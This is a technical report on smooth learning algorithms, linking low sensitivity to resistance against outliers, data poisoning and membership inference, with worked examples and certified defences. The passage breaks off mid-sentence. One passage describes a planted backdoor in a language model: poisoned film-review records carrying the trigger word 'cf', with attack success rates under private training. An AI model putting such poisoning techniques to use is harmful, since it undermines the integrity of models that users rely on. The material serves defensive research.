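# Smooth learning algorithms: how low sensitivity to training data limits both outliers and membership inference

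## What a smooth learning algorithm is and what it is said to protect against

In statistics and machine learning, a learning algorithm is smooth when a small change to its training data changes its output only a little. A learning algorithm, or learner, is any procedure that maps a dataset to an output, such as averaging a column of incomes, fitting a regression line or training a spam filter on a million messages. A deterministic learner maps a dataset x to a single output f(x). Many learners involve chance because they start from random weights, shuffle the data or add noise on purpose. These learners map x to a probability distribution over outputs, P(· | x), so two runs on the same data may give different models.

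Smoothness matters for two reasons that researchers mostly studied separately. Robust statistics tries to keep a few bad records from deciding the result, since datasets contain errors, rare cases and sometimes sabotage. Privacy research deals with the facts a released model can reveal about the people in its training data. *Robust, Secure and Private Bayesian Inference* (Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and colleagues, 2013) suggested that one property helps with both problems. If similar datasets lead to similar outputs, a few strange records cannot change the output much. An adversary who studies the output also has little evidence for guessing what any one record was, because swapping that record would barely change the output.

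The 2013 preprint states that "there is hope that robustness and privacy may be simultaneously achieved" and that the two are "perhaps" deeply linked. A conference version followed, *Robust and Private Bayesian Inference* (Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues, 2014). The longer journal version, *Differential Privacy for Bayesian Inference through Posterior Sampling* (Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues, 2017), describes them as "in fact deeply linked" and corrects some proofs and constants. It also shows that the standard textbook pairings of model and prior give only very weak privacy without modification, but that a small change to the prior fixes this.

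Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei had already built private versions of outlier-resistant statistics in 2009, as Dimitrakakis and colleagues acknowledge. Brown (2026), in the lecture notes *Robustness and Privacy*, dates the first recognition of a link between robustness and privacy to almost immediately after the modern definition of privacy appeared. The Bayesian approach was new in 2013. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior (a distribution over possible parameters θ), updates it on the data to get a posterior, and can release random draws from that posterior instead of one best estimate. Under conditions on the prior and on how sharply the likelihood changes with the data, the posterior is already smooth, so no separate noise-adding step is needed.

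### Measuring a change in the data

An outlier is a record far from the pattern of the rest, whether by error, malice or plain rarity. No single formula defines it, but a common rule flags record xᵢ when

|xᵢ − m| > c · s,

where m is the centre of the data, s its typical spread, and c a cut-off that the analyst picks. An outlier need not be a mistake. A billionaire in an income survey is an outlier and also a correct entry.

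Contamination is the replacement of some share of the records by arbitrary ones. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, distinguishes a milder and a harsher version. In the model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, a share η of the records comes from some other, possibly hostile, source. In the strong contamination model the adversary first looks at all n records and then replaces any ηn of them. Write k for the number of changed records, and the harsher version becomes a statement about distance: the learner receives some dataset y in place of the true x, with

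ρ(x, y) ≤ k = ηn, where ρ(x, y) is the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ yᵢ.

Neighbouring datasets are two datasets of equal size that differ in one record, so that ρ(x, y) = 1. (Some authors instead call two datasets neighbours when adding one record to the first gives the second.) Robust statistics and privacy research both study how changing the data affects an algorithm's output, but robust statisticians typically consider changes to a fixed fraction of the data, and privacy researchers a change to a single record.

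A Lipschitz condition then turns "changes only a little" into a number. It is a bound saying that the output changes by at most a constant L times the change in the input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ρ(x, y) for all datasets x and y.

### A hundred values and one bad one

If a hundred values between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5, replacing a single 0.5 with 1,000 raises the mean to 10.495, which is far from every value in the data. Anyone who sees this mean and knows that ordinary values lie between 0 and 1 can tell that the data contain an outlier. If there is only one, they can also work out its approximate size. The hundred values sum to 1,049.5 and the other ninety-nine sum to between 0 and 99, so the outlier lies between 950.5 and 1,049.5.

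If we instead clip every value to the range 0 to 1 before averaging, anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below 0 counts as 0. The 1,000 becomes a 1, the sum is 50.5 and the mean is 0.505, which does not reveal that there was an outlier. Replacing one record now moves the mean by at most 1/100, or 0.01, which happens when a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. This maximum is the learner's sensitivity, the largest change in its output when one record is replaced. Replacing k records moves the clipped mean by at most k/100, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1/n.

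Clipping biases the mean when some honest values lie outside the chosen range, even if nobody has tampered with the data. Kamath shows how the choice of range trades this bias against sensitivity. A wider range reduces the bias but raises the sensitivity, so it protects less.

The example also shows that what a Lipschitz condition guarantees depends on the distance it uses. If ρ sums the absolute differences |xᵢ − yᵢ| instead of counting changed records, the plain, unclipped mean satisfies the condition with the same constant, L = 1/100. In the example, the data moved by 999.5 and the output by 9.995. When ρ counts changed records, no finite L works for the plain mean, because the replacement value can be arbitrarily large. The 2013 preprint refers to "continuous mappings", which, read literally, would include the plain mean because it is a continuous function. Protection against outliers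 needs the counting distance or a bound on how large a value can be.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of distance ρ open, which lets their theory cover location traces, networks and other data that do not come as a table of records. To turn such a guarantee into one about a single replaced record, the user has to work out how far apart two neighbouring datasets can be under the chosen distance.

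### Why privacy needs close distributions

Clipping limits the outlier's effect on the mean, but it does not hide anyone's record. An adversary who knows 99 of the 100 values can multiply the published mean by 100, subtract what those 99 contribute, and recover the last value exactly, up to the clipping. This works because the learner is deterministic, so no noise hides even a tiny shift in the mean. Privacy therefore requires a random output whose distribution barely depends on any one record, so that any output the adversary sees could plausibly have come from a dataset in which that record was different.

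The standard assumption in this field is an adversary who knows everyone's data except one person's, since a guarantee against that adversary also holds against anyone who knows less. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore rule out the usual Bayesian practice of answering each query with the single best response. They note that a deterministic response like this cannot be private in the formal sense, so they answer queries using random draws from the posterior.

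A common and more modest attack is membership inference, which means deciding from a learner's output whether a given record was in its training data. Attackers may use a model's predictions, its internal activations or its gradients, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Yeom, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned the attack into a game. Draw n records, train a model on them, and flip a fair coin. Depending on the coin, show the adversary either one of the training records or a fresh record from the same source, and ask which it was. The adversary's score is

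advantage = Pr[answers "member" | member] − Pr[answers "member" | non-member],

the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Random guessing scores 0, and perfect detection scores 1.

How well any such adversary can do depends on how close the output distributions are when a record changes, and there are several ways to measure that. Write P and Q for the learner's output distributions on two neighbouring datasets x and y. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event B:

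TV(P, Q) = max over B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

It runs from 0 to 1, and it caps the advantage of anyone trying to tell x from y by looking at one output. KL divergence is the average log ratio between the two distributions, taken under the first:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(θ) · ln( P(θ) / Q(θ) ),

with an integral in place of the sum when the outputs θ are continuous. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite when P gives weight to outputs that Q rules out. Dimitrakakis and colleagues state their robustness result in this measure.

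Differential privacy is the strictest of these measures when its second parameter, δ, is zero. A learner satisfies it, with parameters ε and δ, if for neighbouring datasets the probability of any output event differs by at most a factor e to the ε plus δ:

P(B | x) ≤ e^ε · P(B | y) + δ for all neighbouring x and y and every event B.

*Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) informally describes differential privacy as a bound on the influence that any one person's record can have on the output. With δ = 0, the bound applies even to very rare events. Suppose some output has a one-in-a-million chance under x and no chance under y. This gap adds very little to the total variation distance, but differential privacy with δ = 0 forbids it, because an adversary who saw that output would know for certain that the data were x.

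We can see how the measures behave by adding Laplace noise to the clipped mean. The Laplace distribution is symmetric with a sharp peak, and its scale equals the average size of the noise. According to Kamath, a single number can be made private in this way by setting the scale to the sensitivity divided by ε. The table uses the worst pair of neighbouring datasets, whose clipped means differ by the full 0.01.

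| Noise scale (average error added) | ε (with δ = 0) | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no finite value | 1 | infinite |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Without noise, an adversary can tell the two datasets apart perfectly, however close their means are. Noise of scale 0.01, about as large as one record's influence, reduces the adversary's advantage to at most 0.39. Noise of scale 0.1 reduces it to about 0.05, but the published mean of values between 0 and 1 is then off by 0.1 on average, which many users would not accept. With ten thousand values, the sensitivity falls to 0.0001, and the same ε requires a hundred times less noise. If the values had no bounds, the plain mean would require infinite noise, so low sensitivity is what makes privacy possible without too much loss of accuracy.

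The claim that one property gives both protections needs some care, because their requirements differ slightly. Kamath notes that resistance to contamination requires only that the output stay close when the uncorrupted data are well behaved. Privacy requires the whole distribution of outputs to stay close on every dataset.

Yeom and colleagues showed that a malicious party could replace a stable training algorithm with one that is nearly as stable but whose models reveal exactly whether a record was in the training data to anyone who knows how to query them. Stable here means that replacing a training record changes the model's loss on that record very little on average. They built such an algorithm for deep image classifiers, with very little loss of accuracy. The attack requires someone to tamper with the training process, so it isn't evidence that ordinary stable algorithms leak in this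 way, but it shows that stability of the average loss alone doesn't guarantee privacy.

### Other things that go by the name of smoothness

Machine learning uses "smooth" for at least three properties, and it is easy to mistake a guarantee about one for a guarantee about another. This report is about smoothness in the training data. For a spam filter, this means that adding or swapping one message in the training corpus barely changes the filter. Smoothness in the model's parameters means that slightly changing the filter's internal weights barely changes its error on a given message. Smoothness in the input at test time means that changing a word or two in an incoming message barely changes how the filter classifies it. Test-time robustness, which means that a trained model's predictions stay stable when someone perturbs the input, is smoothness of this last kind and accounts for much of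 what people mean by "adversarial robustness" in image recognition.

None of these implies the others. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same jagged classifier is perfectly smooth in the training data, but small changes to a test input can sharply change its predictions. A learner that predicts the mean of its training values for every input is perfectly steady at test time, but one bad record can shift its prediction by any amount.

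Smoothness in the parameters is not enough either. For example, the loss |θ − x| never changes faster than θ does, and the value of θ that minimises its total over a dataset is the median. In a dataset of fifty-one zeros and fifty ones, changing a single zero to a one moves the median from 0 to 1.

These notions appear together in proofs, which is partly why they get confused. Yeom and colleagues cite a private training method that relies on a loss that is Lipschitz and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) in the parameters. The designer uses these properties to derive smoothness in the data. The Bayesian results of Dimitrakakis and colleagues instead use a likelihood that changes slowly with the data when the parameter is held fixed.

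### Who has something to lose

People who rely on a model face the danger that a few training records decide what it does. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, describes attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past messages. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. A more focused attack kept particular emails from reaching their recipients. Blaine Nelson and Benjamin Rubinstein, who both worked on that study, later co-wrote the papers on smoothness, and the 2017 version uses a spam filter as its example of a learned output.

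Membership in a dataset can itself be private information. Yeom and colleagues give the example of health research, where knowing that someone was in the patient group rather than the healthy comparison group reveals a diagnosis.

A real example comes from genetics. In *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) could detect a person's DNA in a mixture to which that person had contributed less than 0.1%. They also pointed out that the method could reveal whether someone had taken part in a medical study that published allele frequencies, the shares of a group's gene copies that carry each variant. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, afterwards tightened access to such data, as *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies* recounts.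 An allele frequency is a very smooth statistic, since one participant in a study of a thousand people changes it by at most 0.001. But the studies published these frequencies without noise for a great many positions on the genome, and one person's small effects add up across them.

Attacks on large language models have so far done much less well. The benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tested membership inference on such models with carefully matched members and non-members, and the best attack reached an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. Curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than any other data. These results don't limit how well future attacks could do, which is why a proved bound is attractive.

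The risk also varies between records. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (2024) reports that in data with many outlying values, such as incomes, the records that most influence a noisy statistic typically lose the most privacy. In an income survey, those records belong to the few very high earners, who also pull the average away from what everyone else earns.

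## Measuring a learner's sensitivity and limiting what outliers can do

The sensitivity of the clipped mean is easy to find because the worst replacement has the same effect whatever the other ninety-nine values are. For most learners, including medians and spam filters, how much one record can change the result depends on the rest of the data. Researchers therefore use several measures of sensitivity, and a learner can have low sensitivity by one measure and high sensitivity by another.

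### Sensitivity on every dataset and on one dataset

The sensitivity of the clipped mean was a global sensitivity, the worst case over all pairs of neighbouring datasets:

GS = max |f(x) − f(y)| over all x and y with ρ(x, y) = 1.

Local sensitivity keeps x fixed at the data in hand and lets only y vary:

LS(x) = max |f(x) − f(y)| over all y with ρ(x, y) = 1.

The local modulus of continuity also starts from the data in hand, but allows k replacements instead of one:

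ω(x; k) = max |f(x) − f(y)| over all y with ρ(x, y) ≤ k.

With k = 1 it equals the local sensitivity, as Brown points out. It never exceeds k times the global sensitivity, because the k replacements can be made one at a time.

We can work out all three by hand for the median. Suppose we have 101 sorted values, so that the median is the 51st. To push it up as far as possible, an adversary replaces k values at or below the median with enormous ones, and the new median is the (51 + k)th value of the old dataset. Pushing it down works the same way in reverse, so ω(x; k) is the distance from the median to the kth value above it or below it, whichever is larger. If the data are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, one replacement moves the median by at most 0.01 and ten move it by at most 0.1. Fifty replacements leave it between 0 and 1, but fifty-one let the adversary put it anywhere.

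Local sensitivity is usually much smaller than global sensitivity, but scaling the noise in a private release to local sensitivity can leak information, because it can differ sharply between neighbouring datasets. If 52 of the 101 values are ones and 49 are zeros, no single replacement changes the median, so the local sensitivity is 0. Changing one of the ones to a zero raises the local sensitivity to 1. An analyst who scaled noise to local sensitivity would add none to the first dataset's median but a substantial amount to the second's, which would help an observer tell the two datasets apart.

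Chaudhuri and Hsu (2012), in *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation*, use a variant that Kobbi Nissim and co-authors proposed in 2007. Smooth sensitivity takes the local sensitivity of every dataset y, discounts it by its distance from x, and keeps the largest result:

SS(x) = max over y of e^(−b·ρ(x, y)) · LS(y), where b > 0 sets how fast the discount grows.

Suppose 70 of the values are zeros and 31 are ones. The nearest dataset on which one replacement can change the median has 51 zeros and is 19 replacements away. With b = 0.1, the smooth sensitivity is e^(−1.9), or about 0.15. The local sensitivity is 0, and the global sensitivity for values between 0 and 1 is 1.

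### Influence functions and breakdown points

Robust statisticians ask similar questions about a distribution instead of a dataset. Write T(F) for the value that an estimator settles on when it has unlimited data from a distribution F. The influence function describes what happens when a tiny share η of the data moves to a single point z:

IF(z) = limit, as η → 0, of [ T((1 − η)F + η·δ_z) − T(F) ] / η,

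where δ_z is the distribution that puts everything on z. For the mean, with μ the mean of F, the contaminated value is (1 − η)μ + ηz, so the influence function is z − μ. It grows without limit as z moves away.

For the median, suppose a fraction η of the data is planted at a value z far above it. Half of the contaminated data must lie below the new median m′, so (1 − η)·F(m′) = 1/2, where F(m′) is the share of clean data below m′. For small η, F(m′) is about 1/2 + η/2, so the median moves by about η/(2p), where p is the density of the clean data at the median. The influence function is therefore 1/(2p) for every z above the median and −1/(2p) for every z below it, which means that planted values of 2 and 1,000 shift the median equally if both lie above it.

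Gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all z. It is infinite for the mean of unbounded data and 1/(2p) for the median, where p is the density at the median. Chaudhuri and Hsu proved a lower bound on the error of private estimators that grows with gross-error sensitivity. For example, take n values between 0 and a, with ε = 0.1. For any given distribution, every private estimator of the mean has an expected error of at least a/(8n) on some distribution close to it.

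The breakdown point covers large contaminations, which the influence function does not. It is the smallest share of records that an adversary must replace to push the estimate beyond any limit. The table compares the mean and the median on the 101 evenly spaced values. Replacement values can be any number unless the row restricts them.

| Measure | What it measures | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
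| Global sensitivity, values confined to 0–1 | Worst effect of one record on any dataset | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Global sensitivity, any values | The same, without a range | infinite | infinite |
| Local sensitivity | Worst effect of one record on these data | infinite | 0.01 |
| Local modulus, k = 10 | Worst effect of ten records on these data | infinite | 0.1 |
| Gross-error sensitivity (uniform distribution on 0–1) | Strongest pull, per unit share, of a tiny contamination | infinite | 0.5 |
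| Breakdown point | Smallest share that can push the estimate anywhere | 1/101 | 51/101 |

A procedure that seems careful can have a low breakdown point. One common practice is to drop every value more than three standard deviations from the mean and average the rest. Planted records raise both the mean and the standard deviation, which the rule uses to decide what to drop. If they make up a share η of the data and all sit at the same distant value, they lie about √((1 − η)/η) standard deviations from the mean. At η = 5% this distance is 4.4, so the rule removes them. At η = 10% it is 3, so the rule keeps them and the adversary can push the average anywhere. Measuring distance from the median, in units of a median-based spread, raises the breakdown point to about one half.

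### Resisting outliers without smoothness everywhere

In the first row of the table, the median appears worse than the mean. When values are confined to 0–1, replacing one record changes the mean by less than 0.01 but can move the median by the whole range. In the earlier case of 51 zeros and 50 ones, for example, replacing a single zero with a one changes the median from 0 to 1.

But this dataset is unusual because it is balanced so exactly that one replacement can switch the median between two answers. In 101 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the values next to the median are typically about 0.025 apart, so one replacement can move the median by only a few hundredths. With 10,001 draws, the gap shrinks to about 0.00025.

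The usual definition of a robust estimator allows for such exceptions. In Brown's version, an estimator is robust to a share η of corruption, with error α and failure probability β, if the following holds with probability at least 1 − β over a clean sample x of n records from F:

|f(y) − μ(F)| ≤ α for every y with ρ(x, y) ≤ ηn,

where μ(F) is the quantity to estimate. This covers the strong contamination model, and the exceptional samples, such as a near tie, go into β.

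The median of 10,001 normal draws meets this definition easily. An adversary who replaces a tenth of them can move the median to about the 60th percentile of the clean data, which is 0.25 above the true centre. Sampling error adds a little, but the total error exceeds 0.3 in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

The median can resist outliers much better than the clipped mean, even though the clipped mean satisfies a Lipschitz condition on all datasets and the median satisfies no such condition. Suppose the honest values all lie close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the analyst clips to the range 0–1. Replacing a tenth of the values with ones moves the clipped mean by 0.05, or five standard deviations, but moves the median by only 0.0025, a twentieth as much.

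So a Lipschitz condition over all datasets is enough to limit the damage from outliers, but it isn't necessary. Its advantage is that it requires no assumptions about the honest data. Relying on the median requires assuming that the data are not close to a tie, and for yes-or-no data, where the median is the majority answer, ties are a real possibility.

### A bound for training with a penalty

Few learners have a formula as simple as the mean or the median. Many of them instead search for the parameter θ that minimises the average loss on the training data plus a penalty on large parameters:

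F_x(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ) + (λ/2) · |θ|².

Here ℓ(θ, xᵢ) measures how badly θ fits record xᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression and support vector machines, two standard classification methods, usually take this form. Suppose the loss is convex in θ (it never bends downwards) and its slope in θ is at most L for every possible record. The penalty then makes F_x strongly convex with constant λ, so moving a distance r from the minimum raises F_x by at least (λ/2)·r².

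These conditions are enough to bound the global sensitivity. Let x and y differ only in record j, let θ minimise F_x and let θ′ minimise F_y. Strong convexity gives one inequality for each dataset:

F_x(θ′) − F_x(θ) ≥ (λ/2) · |θ − θ′|²

F_y(θ) − F_y(θ′) ≥ (λ/2) · |θ − θ′|².

Add them. The penalty and the n − 1 shared records cancel, and only the two versions of record j remain:

λ · |θ − θ′|² ≤ (1/n) · { [ℓ(θ′, xⱼ) − ℓ(θ, xⱼ)] + [ℓ(θ, yⱼ) − ℓ(θ′, yⱼ)] }.

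Each square bracket compares the loss on one record at two parameter values, so it is at most L·|θ − θ′|. The right-hand side is therefore at most (2L/n)·|θ − θ′|, and dividing both sides by λ·|θ − θ′| gives

|θ − θ′| ≤ 2L / (λn).

With n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and L = 1, replacing one record moves the parameters by at most 0.02. Replacing k records amounts to k such replacements in sequence, so it moves the parameters by at most 0.02k.

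This also limits how much predictions can change. Suppose a linear spam filter represents each message as a feature vector a of length at most 1, and calls the message spam if its score θ·a is above zero. Replacing one training record shifts any score by at most 0.02, so a message that scores 0.5 will still be called spam unless an adversary replaces at least 25 of the 10,000 training messages. Adding noise on the scale of 0.02 to the parameters would also make them private, though the amount needed depends on ε and the number of parameters.

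The protection weakens in proportion to the share of bad records. If 1% of the data are bad, the bound is 2, which is large compared with scores of around 0.5. A larger λ shrinks the bound but pulls all parameters harder towards zero, which reduces accuracy even on clean data. Clipping has the same tradeoff, since a narrower range gives more protection but adds bias.

The bound also assumes that training finds the exact minimum. If the software stops when the objective is τ above its minimum, strong convexity only guarantees that the result is within √(2τ/λ) of the true minimiser. With λ = 0.01 and τ equal to one millionth, that distance is 0.014. Two runs on neighbouring datasets could then differ by 0.02 plus twice 0.014, or about 0.048, with more of the difference due to stopping early than to the replaced record.

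The condition on the slope is essential, because strong convexity alone does not limit how far one record can move the estimate. The squared loss ½(θ − x)², for example, has slope |θ − x|, which is unbounded. With the penalty, the minimiser is the plain mean divided by 1 + λ. In the example of a hundred values in which one 0.5 becomes 1,000, the plain mean moves by 9.995, and the penalised estimate with λ = 0.01 still moves by 9.896.

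The standard remedy is a loss such as Huber's, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its slope never exceeds a chosen cut-off. In regression, the gradient with respect to the coefficients also grows with the size of a record's features, so an analyst has to limit those too. Otherwise, a record with extreme features and a modest error can still move the fit a long way.

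A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the two opening inequalities fail, and replacing one record could in principle lead training to an entirely different solution. Bounds for neural networks usually rely on randomness in training instead.

### What a private learner guarantees against several bad records

Suppose a learner is ε-private with δ = 0, and on clean data x it fails with probability at most β. "Fails" can mean anything the user dislikes, for example an estimate more than α from the truth. Write W for the set of failing outputs. Now an adversary replaces k records and produces y. We can get from x to y through k − 1 intermediate datasets, changing one record each time. The definition of differential privacy, applied to W at each step, gives

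P(W | x₁) ≤ e^ε · β

P(W | x₂) ≤ e^ε · P(W | x₁) ≤ e^(2ε) · β

and so on, until

P(W | y) ≤ e^(kε) · β.

This property is called group privacy. Its proof does not require convexity or a bound on the size of the bad records, because differential privacy covers every possible replacement.

If ε = 0.5 and k = 4 records are bad, the factor is e², about 7.4, so a failure probability of 0.001 on clean data rises to at most 0.0074. With k = 20, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the bound for the same learner is 22, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee a failure probability under 1% with 20 bad records, the learner would have to fail on clean data less than about once in 2.2 million runs.

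Brown notes that an ε-private learner can always tolerate 1/ε changed records if its user accepts a failure probability e times higher, and calls this a rather weak level of robustness. With ε = 0.5, as here, that is two records, however large the dataset. Robust statisticians want to tolerate a constant share, such as 1%. In a dataset of 10,000 records, that is 100 records, and the failure probability could be e⁵⁰ times higher, or about 5 × 10²¹. With 100,000 records, the factor is e⁵⁰⁰. For this guarantee to be useful, the failure probability on clean data would have to shrink exponentially as the dataset grows.

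Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, turned this into a general theorem. Up to a constant factor, a private learner tolerates a share of corrupted records equal to the smaller of

log(1/β) / (εn) and log(1/δ) / (εn + log n).

The second expression matters because practical private learners nearly always have a positive δ. Each step in the chain also adds δ, so the bound becomes e^(kε)·(β + kδ). With ε = 0.5 and a typical δ of 0.00001, the bound exceeds 1 at k = 18, even for a learner that never fails on clean data. Gathering more data doesn't help unless δ also shrinks exponentially.

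An ordinary randomised algorithm can easily make its failure probability tiny by running many times and combining the answers. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that a private learner can't do this freely, because each run uses the sensitive data again and leaks a little more. But they also show that the best private estimators often have tiny failure probabilities anyway. For example, to estimate the mean of d normal variables with failure probability β, the best known private method needs a number of records that grows with d + log(1/β). Cutting β to e^(−d) only doubles this sum. With a failure probability this small, and for a fixed accuracy and ε, the method tolerates a constant share of outliers without modification.

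The theorem can guarantee much less robustness when log(1/β) multiplies the other terms in the number of records an algorithm needs than when it is added to them. Georgiev and Hopkins studied estimation of a long list of means of which only s are non-zero. One of their algorithms needs roughly s² + log(1/β) records, so the theorem makes it robust to corruption of a nearly constant share of them. A much faster one needs about s² · log(1/β). This limits log(1/β) to about n/s², so the share of corrupted records the algorithm is guaranteed to tolerate falls as s grows. It may still tolerate many outliers in practice, but its privacy doesn't prove that it will.

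The link between robustness and privacy also works in reverse, so private learning with high reliability can be as computationally hard as robust learning. One example is learning parity functions, which return whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are on. Fast private algorithms can learn these functions from clean examples. But Georgiev and Hopkins show that, with the same amount of data, they cannot be as reliable as slow ones unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. A fast private learner with that reliability would also cope with a constant share of wrong labels, a problem known to be computationally hard.

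### Certificates for trained networks

Group privacy can certify that planted training records did not change a particular prediction. Suppose a private training method with ε = 0.5 labels a certain image "cat" in 90% of training runs, so the probability β of any other label is 0.1. Changing three records raises that probability to at most 0.1 · e^1.5, or 0.45, so "cat" still wins a majority. With four changed records the bound is 0.74, which no longer guarantees a majority. The user trains many models, takes a vote and publishes the majority label along with the number of changed records it can withstand.

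In practice, the 90% has to be estimated from a finite number of runs. Even fifty unanimous runs show only that the true share is above 87%, with 99.9% confidence, so strong certificates require many runs.

The standard private training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step it takes a small random batch, computes a parameter change for each record, shortens any change that exceeds a fixed maximum length (clipping), and adds normal noise to the total. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies image classifiers trained this way on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs). It uses the full curve of ε against δ instead of one pair, which avoids much of the looseness of the simple group bound. It also handles attackers who both plant training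 records and alter the test image, by adding noise to the test image and combining the two guarantees.

The paper's training settings show roughly how strong such certificates are. On CIFAR-10 it used noise three times the clipping length, batches of 128 and eight passes over the data. It found that, with settings like these, DP-SGD behaves almost exactly like simply adding normal noise. Under that approximation, detecting one added or removed record is as hard as telling apart two unit-variance normal distributions whose means differ by 0.048, which is Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 0.048. For k records the gap is 0.048k, so it grows linearly rather than exponentially.

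If 90% of runs agree on a label, adding or removing up to 26 records in a dataset of 50,000 can't change the majority label. At 99% agreement the limit rises to 48, but confirming 99% agreement takes nearly 700 unanimous runs. Doubling the number of passes over the data would lower the 26 to 18, because each pass gives a planted record more chances to influence the model.

The same paper compares DP-SGD with Deep Partition Aggregation, which needs no noise. This method splits the data into parts, for example 100, trains a model on each and takes a vote. One added record can affect only one part, so a vote of 90 to 10 withstands 39 added records. But each model trains on only 500 of the 50,000 photographs.

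In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act by collecting rewards. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) certifies systems that learn from a fixed archive of recorded play. The archive held two million recorded steps, called transitions, for each game, and the team trained fifty private copies of each system.

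| Game and learning method | Noise (multiple of clipping length) | Average score, against score without noise | Transitions tolerated per decision, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 1 | 16.9 against 20.1 | 128 |
| Freeway, DQN | 3 | 16.0 against 20.1 | 160 |
| Breakout, DQN | 1 | 366.6 against 385.4 | 3.4 |
| Breakout, DQN | 2 | 268.4 against 385.4 | 17.7 |
| Breakout, C51 | 2 | 102.7 against 389.3 | 22.0 |

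DQN and C51 are two common learning methods. Protecting against bad transitions lowers the score much more in some games than in others. In Freeway, protecting against 160 bad transitions lowers the score by a fifth, while in Breakout, protecting the C51 system against 22 bad transitions out of two million lowers its score by almost three quarters.

Liu and colleagues also certify the average score. Group privacy applies to averages as well as probabilities, so a system with an expected score J between 0 and b still has an expected score of at least e^(−ε)·(J − bδ) after poisoning, where ε and δ are the values for the whole group of changed records. This guarantees at least half the score in Freeway even if an attacker corrupts 7.17% of the recorded games (about 70 of 976), and in Breakout even if an attacker corrupts 2.05% (about 75 of 3,648).

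These certified numbers may be too high. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* found an error in a 2023 paper on certificates for classifiers by Liu and several of the same co-authors. That paper's group-privacy formula assumed that changing r records can shift the clipped total no more than changing one record can, but the correct limit is r times as large. The 2025 work uses the same kind of training noise and cites the 2023 paper for its basic guarantee, so it may also use the faulty formula.

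In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) follow training step by step and calculate, for each parameter, a range that contains every value it could take under any allowed change to the data. This does not require privacy. If every model within the final ranges gives the same prediction, no allowed change to the data can alter that prediction. In effect, this bounds the local modulus of continuity for a neural network. The ranges are deliberately too wide, so the method can fail to certify a safe prediction but never certifies an unsafe one. Sosnin and colleagues also use these bounds to estimate smooth sensitivity, so that a private release can add less noise than the global worst case would require.

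The evidence for large language models so far comes from attacks, not certificates. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, a software library for testing how defences interact, planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model. They adapted the model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, using the 67,349 training records of SST-2. The planted records contained the meaningless word "cf" and a label of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeds when a test review containing "cf" gets that label.

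| Planted records | Attack success without privacy | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 95.8% without private training or poisoned data. Private training lowered it by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues read this as the pattern that group privacy predicts, with strong protection against a few records and none against many. The results match that prediction in direction but not in size. At ε = 1 and 67 records, the group-privacy factor is e⁶⁷, about 10²⁹, so the theorem guarantees nothing in the case where the defence worked best. The factor is even larger at ε = 8, yet the attack succeeded only 3.6% of the time. Something other than the formal privacy level probably accounts for much of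 the protection. A study that Waheed and colleagues cite attributes it to clipping alone, which would explain why the two privacy levels gave such similar results. Another study found that private models can be easier to poison than ordinary ones.

The experiment also tried only one attack, with a single fixed trigger word. An attacker who knew about the clipping might choose records that still work after it, and a measured success rate, unlike a certificate, gives no guarantee against such an attacker. With 3,367 planted records, 5% of the data, clipping no longer helps even against this simple attack. Those records all push the model in the same direction, and limiting each one doesn't stop their effects from adding up.

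## Limiting what an adversary can tell about one record

An attacker who wants to steer a spam filter has to change its behaviour noticeably, and clipping makes that hard. But an adversary who only wants to know whether a particular message was in the training data may be able to tell from a shift too small to change any prediction, if they can measure it precisely.

### Membership inference as a test between two datasets

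Let x be a dataset that contains the target's record, and let y be the neighbouring dataset with somebody else's record in its place. The adversary knows both datasets, sees one output of the learner and has to decide which dataset produced it. Any attack, however elaborate, amounts to choosing a set B of outputs. If the output falls in B the adversary answers "member", and otherwise "non-member". An attack that involves chance is a mixture of such sets. So

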